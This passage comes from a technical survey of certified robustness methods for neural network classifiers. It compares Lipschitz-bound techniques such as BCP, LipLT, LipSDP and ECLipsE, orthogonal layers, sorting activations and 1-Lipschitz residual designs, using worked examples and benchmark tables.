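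A tighter bound also allows a network to be steeper. In the supplement, Lee and colleagues report that the product of the spectral norms up to the last hidden layer was 17.2% larger after training with BCP than without it. The tighter bound therefore led partly to a less restricted network, which can fit the data better, rather than only to smaller radii.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The strongest competitor was CAP, which relaxes the worst-case problem to a convex one and bounds the answer using the dual of that convex problem. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for three ReLU networks.

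| Method | 4 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 24.39 | 23.42 | not reported |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 37.20 | 38.11 | 33.35 |
| CAP | 50.29 | 50.87 | 51.63 |
| BCP | 49.58 | 51.30 | 50.33 |

BCP performed far better than the methods that use only a ball or only a box. In the supplement, BCP had a better trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy than the same training without the box, so the box itself helped.

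BCP and CAP were close to tied in certified accuracy. BCP led on one network by 0.43 percentage points, and CAP led on the other two by 0.71 and 1.30. BCP's lead was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.6 points that Huang and colleagues later found between runs of their own method on the same architecture. BCP had a clearer advantage in ordinary accuracy, which was 3.7 to 5.6 points higher than CAP's. On MNIST, at a much larger radius of 1.58, BCP also led in certified accuracy, with 47.95% against 43.95%.

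CAP was also sensitive to the radius chosen for training. Its certified accuracy dropped sharply at larger test radii, while BCP's fell almost linearly. For networks trained at 36/255 and tested at twice that radius, certified accuracy was 34.2% with BCP and 23.9% with CAP.

On Tiny ImageNet, BCP reached a certified accuracy of 20.1% and an ordinary accuracy of 28.76%. Lipschitz-margin training and IBP produced networks that predicted the same class for every image, and CAP required too much computation to run.

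BCP was 12 to 24 times faster to train than CAP. On the network with six convolutional layers, one pass through the training data took 56.5 seconds with BCP and 1,369 with CAP. Lee and colleagues estimate that BCP takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On the smaller network, they measured 53 seconds for BCP and 8 for ordinary training. BCP was still slow on Tiny ImageNet, at 3,268 seconds per pass, or almost four days for the full 100 passes.

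BCP no longer has the best results. Huang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on the six-layer network to 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with pairwise sorting. Their comparison also helps explain why GloRo nets, which use no box, had overtaken BCP. When both methods use ReLU, they list 49.3% for the GloRo net and 51.3% for BCP on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet they list 13.2% and 20.0%, but the two architectures differed. These figures conflict with Leino and colleagues' report that their ReLU networks matched or exceeded earlier results. If Huang and colleagues' figures are right, the GloRo nets owed their lead to sorting, and the box was still useful for ReLU networks. However, GloRo training was about four times faster on the same architecture, at 6.5 seconds per pass compared with 26.0 for BCP.

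### The reviewers' objections

The three NeurIPS 2020 reviewers disagreed about the paper. The first called the idea simple and effective. The second found little novelty in BCP, because it combines IBP with a known Lipschitz bound, and considered its improvement over CAP marginal. This reviewer also objected that removing the box would naturally loosen the bound, so the tightness measurements were not very informative without a comparison with IBP. The third had trouble following the algorithm and asked why the comparison with IBP appeared only in the appendix.

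The authors replied that IBP performs badly on Euclidean perturbations. They had tried a wide range of settings and reached only 22.6% to 23.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On novelty, they argued that adding an ordinary IBP box to the final test would achieve nothing, because that box is much looser than the ball. Their new step is to draw a box around the ball's image at every layer, which keeps the intervals narrow enough to exclude some of the ball.

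The second reviewer agreed that the new experiments showed a large improvement over IBP and asked for them to be included in the paper. The published version includes IBP results for CIFAR-10. The third reviewer raised the score to borderline acceptance. The objection about CAP was fair for certified accuracy at the training radius, but it left out the difference in speed and the results on Tiny ImageNet.

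### Perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm

BCP can also certify other kinds of perturbation by starting from a Euclidean ball that contains them. For ℓ∞ perturbations, which change each of N input values by at most ε, this ball has radius √N ε, and BCP propagates it together with the exact box.

Lee and colleagues trained nine CIFAR-10 networks with BCP and nine with IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The median certified accuracy was 24.20% for BCP and 23.68% for IBP, but the best IBP network reached 26.68% and the best BCP network 25.45%. Differences between runs were several times larger than the difference between the medians, so the two methods performed about equally well. CAP reached 16.06%.

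The ball probably added so little because its starting radius is large. For 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the radius is about 1.74, more than twelve times the Euclidean radius of 36/255. A ball that large rarely excludes anything the box allows, so BCP gives almost the same bounds as IBP.

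## Using which neurons can vary and how steeply

BCP uses its box to cut away part of the last ball, but every linear layer still multiplies the ball's radius by the layer's full spectral norm. A bound can keep the radius smaller by using more properties of ReLU than its Lipschitz constant of 1. Many neurons output the same value on the whole perturbation ball, and when a neuron's output does change, it moves in the same direction as its pre-activation.

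### Deleting constant neurons

Huang and colleagues first compute an interval for every pre-activation, as BCP does. If the upper end of a neuron's interval is zero or below, the neuron outputs zero for every perturbed input, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

This is valid because, for any two inputs in the perturbation ball, a ReLU layer's constant neurons have the same outputs, so their columns in the next matrix contribute nothing to the difference. The next ReLU removes any changes produced by the rows that lead into constant neurons in the next layer. The difference therefore grows by at most a factor of the spectral norm of the matrix without these columns and rows, which gives a local Lipschitz bound.

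Deleting rows or columns of a matrix cannot increase its spectral norm. The spectral norm of A is the largest length of Av over all unit vectors v. Deleting column j restricts this maximum to vectors with vⱼ = 0, and a maximum over fewer vectors cannot be larger. Deleting a row removes one entry from Av, which cannot make Av longer. The local bound is therefore never larger than the global product.

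In the worked network, the second hidden neuron stays at zero for every ε up to 1. Deleting it leaves the row (2, 0) of the first matrix and the column (1, 0) of the second. Their norms are 2 and 1, so the local constant is 2, compared with a global product of 4.83. Since the margin is also 2, the √2 test certifies every ε below 0.707. In the row-difference test, the vector (1, −3) shrinks to the single entry 1, and the test certifies every ε below 1, which is the exact answer.

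*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a neuron that never changes. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The layer constants multiply to a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero. Interval arithmetic detects this immediately, and deleting the neuron lowers the bound to zero.

### Training neurons to stay constant

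Deletion helps little on a network that was not trained for it. Huang and colleagues report that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, it lowers the bound from 1.52 billion globally to 481 million locally, which is still too large to be useful. On a network trained with BCP, the bound fell only from 11.35 to 11.08, and certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%.

They therefore use the local bound during training, to compute the worst-case logits. They also give each ReLU a learnable upper limit θ:

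ReLUθ(t) = min(max(t, 0), θ).

The Lipschitz constant is still 1, but a neuron can now be constant in two ways. It outputs zero if its whole interval lies at or below zero, and θ if its whole interval lies at or above θ.

A small example in the paper's appendix shows how much the limit can lower the bound. The first two weight matrices are diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, and the third is the row (1, 1, 1), so the global bound is 9√3, or 15.6. For inputs within ε = 0.1 of x = (1, −1, 0), the second neuron in both hidden layers stays at zero. With an ordinary ReLU, deleting these neurons lowers the bound only to 12.7, because the first neuron, which has the largest weights, still varies. With θ = 1, the first neuron stays at the limit in both layers, so only the third neuron varies and the bound falls to 1.

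Training can reward constant neurons directly through an additional sparsity loss. For a neuron whose pre-activation lies between l and u, this loss is

max(0, u) + w · max(0, θ − l).

The first term is zero when the whole interval lies below zero, and the second is zero when it lies above the limit θ. Both terms cannot be zero at once if θ is positive. Huang and colleagues found that a small weight w of 0.1 worked better. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the sparsity loss with an overall weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, while an overall weight of 0.1 lowered it to 19.8%. They set the overall weight to zero on CIFAR-10, so those results do not depend on this loss.

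Those results, 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with pairwise sorting in 2021, are each the best of three runs. The ReLU runs averaged 53.96%. For sorting, Huang and colleagues put an upper limit on the larger output of each pair and a lower limit on the smaller one. They report that training made more than 45% of rows and columns removable. The network had a tighter local bound than one trained with BCP, even though it had more varying neurons. They conclude that training had deleted the rows and columns that contribute most to the norms and left the others free to fit the data.

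Deletion at test time had a modest direct effect. The trained ReLU network had a global bound of 7.89 and a local bound of 6.68. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, and the local bound raised this to 54.3%. Most of the improvement over earlier networks must have come from training with the tighter bound.

The main drawback is that every input has its own reduced matrices. Power iteration finds a matrix's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. With a global bound, the vector from one training step is a good starting point for the next. With local bounds, Huang and colleagues had to store a vector for every training image and layer. With random starting vectors and only two iterations, certified accuracy fell to 0.5%. Their method took 69.8 seconds for one pass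 through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 26.0 for BCP.

Most images can skip power iteration during testing, which needed 137 iterations on average for one of the layers. The global bound had already certified 51.0% of the images, and the network misclassified another 35.2% either without an attack or under one. Only the remaining 13.8% needed power iteration, and certifying the whole test set took seven minutes.

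### ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1

A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows any slope from −1 to 1, but the slopes of ReLU lie between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues show why the sign matters with the function σ(3x) − σ(2x), where σ is an activation function. If σ can have slopes from −1 to 1, the two terms can reinforce each other, which gives a constant of 5. If its slopes lie between 0 and 1, the second term can only oppose the first, and the constant is at most 3.

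Combettes and Pesquet's bound for two weight matrices uses the same information. Splitting each ReLU into t/2 + |t|/2 gives

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b) = ½ W₂(W₁x + b) + ½ W₂|W₁x + b|.

The first term is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is ½‖W₂W₁‖. The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, so the constant of the second term is at most ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖. Adding the two gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This bound is at most the product of the norms, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖. It is at least half the product, and equals half for the network that computes |x|. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), W₂W₁ is 1 and the product of the norms is 5.10, so the bound is 3.05.

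Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method for deep networks, called LipLT, in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. LT stands for loop transformation, a technique from control theory that subtracts a linear function with the average slope from a nonlinear function. If an activation function has slopes between α and β, subtracting t(α + β)/2 leaves a remainder with Lipschitz constant (β − α)/2. For ReLU, the remainder is |t|/2.

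For three weight matrices, splitting every ReLU in this way gives

m₁ = ‖W₁‖
m₂ = ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ m₁
m₃ = ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖ m₁ + ½‖W₃‖ m₂,

where mₖ bounds the Lipschitz constant from the input to the output of the k-th linear layer. The pattern continues for deeper networks. Multiplying out the recursion gives the same sum as Combettes and Pesquet's general bound, whose number of terms doubles with every layer. With ten weight matrices there are 512 terms, but the recursion needs only 55 norms. These can run in parallel on a graphics processor, so the running time grows about as fast with depth as for the ordinary product.

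In the worked network, we can apply the bound to the margin by replacing W₂ with the row difference (1, −3). Its product with W₁ is (2, −3), which has norm √13, or 3.61, while the product of the separate norms is 6.32. The bound is the average of these two values, 4.97, so it certifies every ε below 0.403, compared with 0.316 for the product of the norms.

Fazlyab and colleagues also trained networks with LipLT. For a correctly classified example of class y, they divide the gap between the score for y and the score for each other class by the Lipschitz bound of that gap. The smallest quotient is the certified radius. The training loss includes a penalty that falls as a smooth approximation of this radius grows.

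On their CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the layer norms and applying the factor √2 gives a constant of 139.75 for the gap between two logits. LipLT lowers this to 23.43 with the same factor, and to an average of 11.26 when applied to each gap directly. With ReLU, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 64.16%, almost ten percentage points above Huang and colleagues' result, although LipLT is still a global bound. The new loss and the new bound both contributed to this gain, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

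A result on MNIST better isolates the effect of the bound. On the same network, at a radius of 1.58, LipLT certified 63.37% of test images and the ordinary product certified barely 1%. However, the network was trained with LipLT, so nothing in its training pushed the product to be small. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy was only 17.98%. The paper describes this as on par with the best methods, though its own comparison lists 23.4% for Huang and colleagues with sorting. Bounding every gap separately is much harder on Tiny ImageNet because its 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, compared with 45 pairs for ten classes.

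### Semidefinite programs

LipLT splits every ReLU in half and then bounds the parts separately. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use the slope limits for all neurons together. For two inputs, let uᵢ be the difference between the pre-activations of neuron i and vᵢ the difference between its outputs. A slope between 0 and 1 means that vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, or equivalently that

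vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now let Δx be the difference between the inputs and Δf the difference between the network's outputs. Suppose we can find a number L and a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 Σ tᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0

for every possible Δx and all numbers vᵢ. For the differences a ReLU network can actually produce, the sum is never negative. Then ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖, and L is a valid global Lipschitz bound.

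In the network for |x|, an input change d gives u = (d, −d) and Δf = v₁ + v₂. With L = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side simplifies to

(d − v₁ + v₂)²,

which is never negative. This proves that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The method, called LipSDP, finds the smallest L by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Here the matrix contains the coefficients of the quadratic expression above, and the unknowns are L² and the multipliers. Semidefinite programs are convex, so a solver can find the best solution instead of stopping at a local one.

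For the margin of the worked network, LipSDP gives √13. If the two inputs change by a and b, the multipliers 3.25 and 13 with L² = 13 turn the left side into

13(a − v₁/2)² + 13(b − v₂)² + (1.5v₁ + 2v₂)².

This certifies every ε below 2/√13, or about 0.555. No global bound can certify more, because the margin has slope √13 wherever both hidden neurons are active. Certifying larger ε, up to the true radius of 1, requires local information.

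Slopes alone are not always enough to find the true global constant, either. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, LipSDP gives 2 instead of 1 because it ignores biases. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x between −1 and 1. This network has the same weights and a Lipschitz constant of 2, so any valid bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and tanh, changing only the biases can raise the true constant of a layer with d neurons from zero to a value that grows in proportion to d.

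The 2019 paper also contained an invalid version with a multiplier for each pair of neurons, whose bounds appeared to almost match the true constants in experiments. This version wrongly assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron. If two pre-activations both rise by 1, one from 0 and the other from −1, the difference between them does not change, but the difference between their outputs changes by 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) therefore uses only one multiplier per neuron.

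### Scaling to larger networks

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input value and every hidden neuron. One of Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks has 62,464 neurons and 3,072 inputs, so its matrix would have 65,536 rows. The time for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, according to ul Abdeen and colleagues, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about eight times as long. Using a single multiplier for each layer reduces the number of unknowns but loosens the bound.

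Most entries of the matrix are zero, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the large constraint with an equivalent collection of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. The computational advantage over the original program grows with depth.

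Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. Geometrically, their method replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. If the input changes by at most ε, the change v after layer i satisfies vᵀMᵢv ≤ ε², where M₀ is the identity matrix and

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

The diagonal matrix Λᵢ contains the layer's multipliers. Unlike a ball, this ellipsoid can be long in one direction and short in another.

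Splitting the large constraint this way is exact. The approximation comes from choosing the multipliers layer by layer instead of all at once, looking ahead only to the next weight matrix. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it with a formula. For the |x| network, ECLipsE-Fast gives √2, which is between the true constant of 1 and the product of the layer norms, 2. For the margin of the worked network, it gives 4.96, almost the same as LipLT.

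Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deep networks, with bounds close to or better than those of competing methods. ECLipsE chooses from the same multipliers as LipSDP, so its bounds can be tighter than those from versions of LipSDP that simplify the problem to save time, but not tighter than those from solving LipSDP in full with one multiplier per neuron.

How the large program is split also matters. In one version that ul Abdeen and colleagues derive, each layer has an independent program, whose solution is the squared spectral norm of that layer's matrix. Multiplying these solutions gives only the ordinary product bound, because no information passes from one layer to the next.

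Rescaling neurons achieves part of what semidefinite programs do, with less computation. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the spectral norms of the weight matrices. In the worked network, moving the factor 2 from the first matrix to the second turns the first into the identity and the row difference into (2, −3). The product of the norms is then √13, the same value LipSDP gives.

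Kuang and colleagues tested this on a three-layer MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons. The ordinary product was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, while searching for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Rescaling achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time, but it cannot entirely replace the slope information. For example, no rescaling brings the product for the |x| network below 2.

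### Combining slopes with intervals

Interval bounds can also narrow the slope limits. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, compute such a range for each neuron. A ReLU's slope is 0 if its whole interval is negative and 1 if its whole interval is positive, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero. A semidefinite program can use these limits by replacing the constraint for neuron i with

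(vᵢ − αᵢuᵢ)(βᵢuᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0,

where αᵢ and βᵢ are the smallest and largest slopes.

The combination helps most with neurons that are active on the whole perturbation ball. Near x = 1, both neurons in ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) are active and the function is x. There are no neurons to delete, so the bound from deletion is still 5.10. With both slopes fixed at 1, the semidefinite program finds the true local constant, 1. Huang and colleagues considered merging weight matrices across active neurons. However, their derivation adds separate norms for the active and varying neurons, and the sum can exceed even the global product.

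The table compares the main methods. For the worked network, each method certifies every ε below the value in the last column when it uses row differences.

| Method | Information used | Main computation | Use in training | Worked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | ReLU's constant of 1 | One norm per layer | Routine | 0.316 |
| LipLT | Slopes from 0 to 1 | Norms of all products of consecutive matrices | Practical, harder with many classes | 0.403 |
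| LipSDP | Slopes from 0 to 1, with a multiplier per neuron | One large semidefinite program | Small networks | 0.555 |
| ECLipsE | The same as LipSDP | One small semidefinite program per layer | Designed for trained networks | 0.555 |
| Deletion | Which neurons are constant near x | One norm per layer and input | Practical, but slower than a global bound | 1 |

Training with LipSDP is difficult because the constraint multiplies the weights by the multipliers, so the problem is convex when the weights are fixed but not when both can change. ul Abdeen and colleagues change variables to make the constraint convex, then alternate between updating the weights and solving a semidefinite program. The link between the new variables and the weights is still not convex, so the procedure may not reach the best network, and each round takes time cubic in the number of neurons. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz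 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

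## Networks built so that the radius does not grow

Developers can restrict a network's layers before training instead of computing a tighter bound afterwards. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, a ball of radius ε still has radius at most ε when it reaches the logits, however deep the network is. The √2 test then certifies every prediction whose margin exceeds √2 ε, which is about 0.2 for ε = 36/255.

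Rescaling a trained ReLU network to meet this condition does not improve its certified radius, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the Lipschitz bound. The constraint helps only if it applies during training, when the weights can still adapt to produce large margins while satisfying it.

### Orthogonal weight matrices

A layer with spectral norm 1 cannot increase distances, but it can shrink them. Dividing the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 by its norm gives the entries 1 and 0.17. If two classes differ mainly in the second coordinate, this layer brings them about six times closer, while the ball's radius stays at ε. A network that does this at every layer has a valid bound but very small margins.

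An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, avoids the problem. For any two inputs u and v,

‖Wu − Wv‖² = (u − v)ᵀWᵀW(u − v) = ‖u − v‖².

An orthogonal matrix maps a ball to a ball of the same radius. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying the norms of consecutive linear layers gives the exact norm of their product. A matrix with more rows than columns can still satisfy WᵀW = I, but one with fewer rows than columns can't, because it sends some directions to zero. The best substitute is WWᵀ = I, which, as Luo and colleagues show, preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to those directions.

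Gradient descent does not preserve orthogonality, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute W from it. The Cayley transform does this in two steps. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It then sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

To see that W preserves lengths, take any vector v and let w = (I + A)⁻¹v. Then v = w + Aw and Wv = w − Aw. Since A is skew-symmetric, w · Aw equals its own negative, so it is zero. Therefore w + Aw and w − Aw both have squared length ‖w‖² + ‖Aw‖², and ‖Wv‖ = ‖v‖. This also shows that I + A is invertible, because w + Aw can be zero only if w is zero.

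For example, if the only non-zero entry of θ is 0.5 in the lower left corner, A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). W is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Changing 0.5 to any other number gives a different rotation, so gradient descent can adjust θ freely.

Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections. This matters little in a layer that ends with pairwise sorting. Swapping the two neurons of a pair before sorting does not change the result, and it turns a reflection into a rotation.

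After training, a program can compute W once and store it. Convolutions require more computation. Brau and colleagues explain that a Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these matrices orthogonal. The network must then apply a Fourier transform and its inverse at every such layer, even after training.

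Other constructions replace the Cayley transform with a different formula.

| Construction | Formula for W | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with A = θ − θᵀ | Orthogonal if the series is complete |
| Björck iteration | Repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), starting from θ | Approaches an orthogonal matrix |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Orthogonal, but needs a matrix square root |
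| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Reflection that reverses the space spanned by θ's columns |
| AOL | Column i of θ divided by the square root of Σⱼ \|θᵀθ\|ᵢⱼ | Norm at most 1, but not exactly orthogonal |

Each step of the Björck iteration replaces every singular value s of the matrix with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. If all the singular values start between 0 and 1, stopping early leaves them below 1, so the layer is still 1-Lipschitz but shrinks inputs along some directions.

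### What ReLU costs in a constrained network

In a plain network with orthogonal weight matrices, only the activation function can shrink distances. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activation functions that never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network computes a linear function, possibly plus a constant.

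For ReLU, one can prove this by removing one layer at a time. Let w be the vector of output weights. The gradient of the output combines only the gradients of active neurons, and the earlier layers together are 1-Lipschitz. The gradient at x therefore has length at most that of the part of w belonging to neurons active at x. Since w has length at most 1, a gradient of length 1 requires every neuron with a non-zero output weight to be active.

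If this holds at almost every input, continuity implies that these neurons never have a negative pre-activation. The last ReLU layer then does not affect the output, so we can delete it and merge the two matrices around it into one. The merged matrix again has norm at most 1. Repeating the step removes every ReLU and leaves a linear function.

The absolute value is not linear, and its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no network of this kind can represent it. With one hidden layer, a constrained ReLU network can represent only |x|/2, because of the factor of 2 found earlier for |x|.

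With two classes, the largest radius that anyone could certify at an input x is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. A classifier can be useful without such a gradient, but it needs one to give exact certificates at all inputs. A constrained ReLU network with one score can therefore give exact certificates at all inputs only if its decision boundary is flat.

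Anil and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks trained on MNIST. They limited two networks, one with ReLU and one with sorting, to a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The steepest slopes of the ReLU network were closer to 8, while the sorting network came much nearer to the limit. Under the tightest constraints, about 10% of the ReLU neurons were active on every training image, so they acted linearly on those images. In an unconstrained network, almost no neuron was active on more than 40% of the images.

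### Sorting folds where ReLU flattens

Pairwise sorting, which Anil and colleagues call MaxMin, avoids this theorem because it treats two neurons together. At almost every input it either leaves a pair alone or swaps its entries, and neither changes the length of a gradient. A network can therefore represent |x| with layer norms that multiply to exactly 1:

1. The first matrix is the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which has norm 1 and turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
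2. Sorting puts the larger entry first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The second matrix is the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which also has norm 1 and returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Sorting a pair of numbers is the same as taking an absolute value in rotated coordinates. Rotating (a, b) by 45 degrees gives ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger number followed by the smaller. For (1, 3), the rotated vector is (−1.41, 2.83), which becomes (1.41, 2.83) after the absolute value, and rotating back gives (3, 1). Sorting therefore folds the plane along the line a = b. The fold preserves distances between points on the same side of that line, whereas ReLU sets every negative input to zero.

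To measure how much this matters, Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on the two. They chose pairs of distributions exactly 1 apart, for which a cone-shaped function achieves this largest difference, and trained constrained networks to find that function. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the ReLU network reached 0.49, the network that sorted neurons in pairs reached 0.88, and the one that sorted all the neurons of a layer together reached 1.00.

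A second experiment separated the effects of the weights and the activation function. It estimated the distance between MNIST digits and the output of an image generator. The true distance is unknown, but every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on it, so a higher estimate is more accurate.

| Activation function | Matrix divided by its spectral norm | Orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
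| Pairwise sorting | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Either change alone raised the value by more than 40%, and both together more than doubled it.

Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. Their theorem covers Euclidean distances between inputs, but after the first layer it constrains the matrices in the ℓ∞ norm instead of the spectral norm. The proof places two networks side by side and takes the maximum or minimum of their outputs. This construction fails for the spectral norm because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix of spectral norm √2. They left the spectral-norm case open, although they claim the result for orthogonal matrices in their conclusion.

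### ReLU with a skip connection

The theorem about linear functions does not rule out ReLU in every 1-Lipschitz network. It assumes that all information passes through the activation function, but a residual block also carries its input past it. For example,

x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

This block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding the constants of its two branches gives 1 + 2 = 3. The addition rule overestimates the constant because the ReLU branch can only subtract from the change in x.

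The same cancellation works with a weight matrix. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use blocks of the form

Φ(x) = x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The slope limits of ReLU are enough to prove that Φ is 1-Lipschitz. Let d be the difference between two inputs, u = Wd the difference between their pre-activations, and v the difference between the ReLU outputs. Each vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, so u · v ≥ ‖v‖². Therefore

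‖d − τWᵀv‖² = ‖d‖² − 2τ u · v + τ²‖Wᵀv‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖v‖².

The condition on τ makes the last term zero or negative, so the distance cannot grow.

Such a block can even sort. With two neurons, τ = 2 and W equal to the row (−1/√2, 1/√2), it turns (a, b) into

(a + ReLU(b − a), b − ReLU(b − a)),

which is the larger number followed by the smaller. ReLU with a skip connection can therefore do everything that pairwise sorting can.

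Murari and colleagues used this to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded (compact) set. Any function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Their first network computes all these linear functions at the start, then sorts their values in successive blocks. The first matrix has one row for each linear function, and its norm may be as large as the square root of the number of rows. The theorem doesn't restrict this norm. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, and the layer norms are no longer enough to prove this.

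Earlier residual designs limit the first matrix to norm 1. These include the convex potential layer (CPL), which sets τ = 2/‖W‖². Brau and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that residual connections make these designs flexible enough, but Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not cover networks with this limit.

The second theorem does constrain every layer. For d inputs, the network needs d + 3 neurons per layer. Two neurons hold the numbers to be sorted, and a third stores the largest minimum so far. The other d carry a copy of the input, from which the network computes the linear functions one at a time. The matrices ensure that each of the first three neurons, and the copy as a whole, moves by at most ε. The full hidden vector can therefore move by up to 2ε, but the output still moves by at most ε because its total weight on these parts is at most 1.

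Neither theorem limits the depth or shows that training will find the right weights. Both concern a single output, while a classifier has several logits. Murari and colleagues extend the first result to several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) later made the blocks more general by allowing several layers inside each one. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over an earlier residual design on 121 tabular datasets.

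### LipNeXt and its predecessors

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had no more than 32 million. They update the orthogonal matrix W directly instead of computing it from an unrestricted θ. Each training step multiplies W by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is small enough that a few terms of the exponential's series approximate it well. The small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

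Each block of LipNeXt, which has no learned convolutions, shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Shifting only moves values around, so it preserves distances exactly. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the blocks could no longer combine neighbouring pixels.

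Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrapped edges preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a row of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves all distances. The proof assumes without justification that an inequality is an equality. The conclusion is correct for kernels no wider than half the image, which include the usual 3 by 3 kernels.

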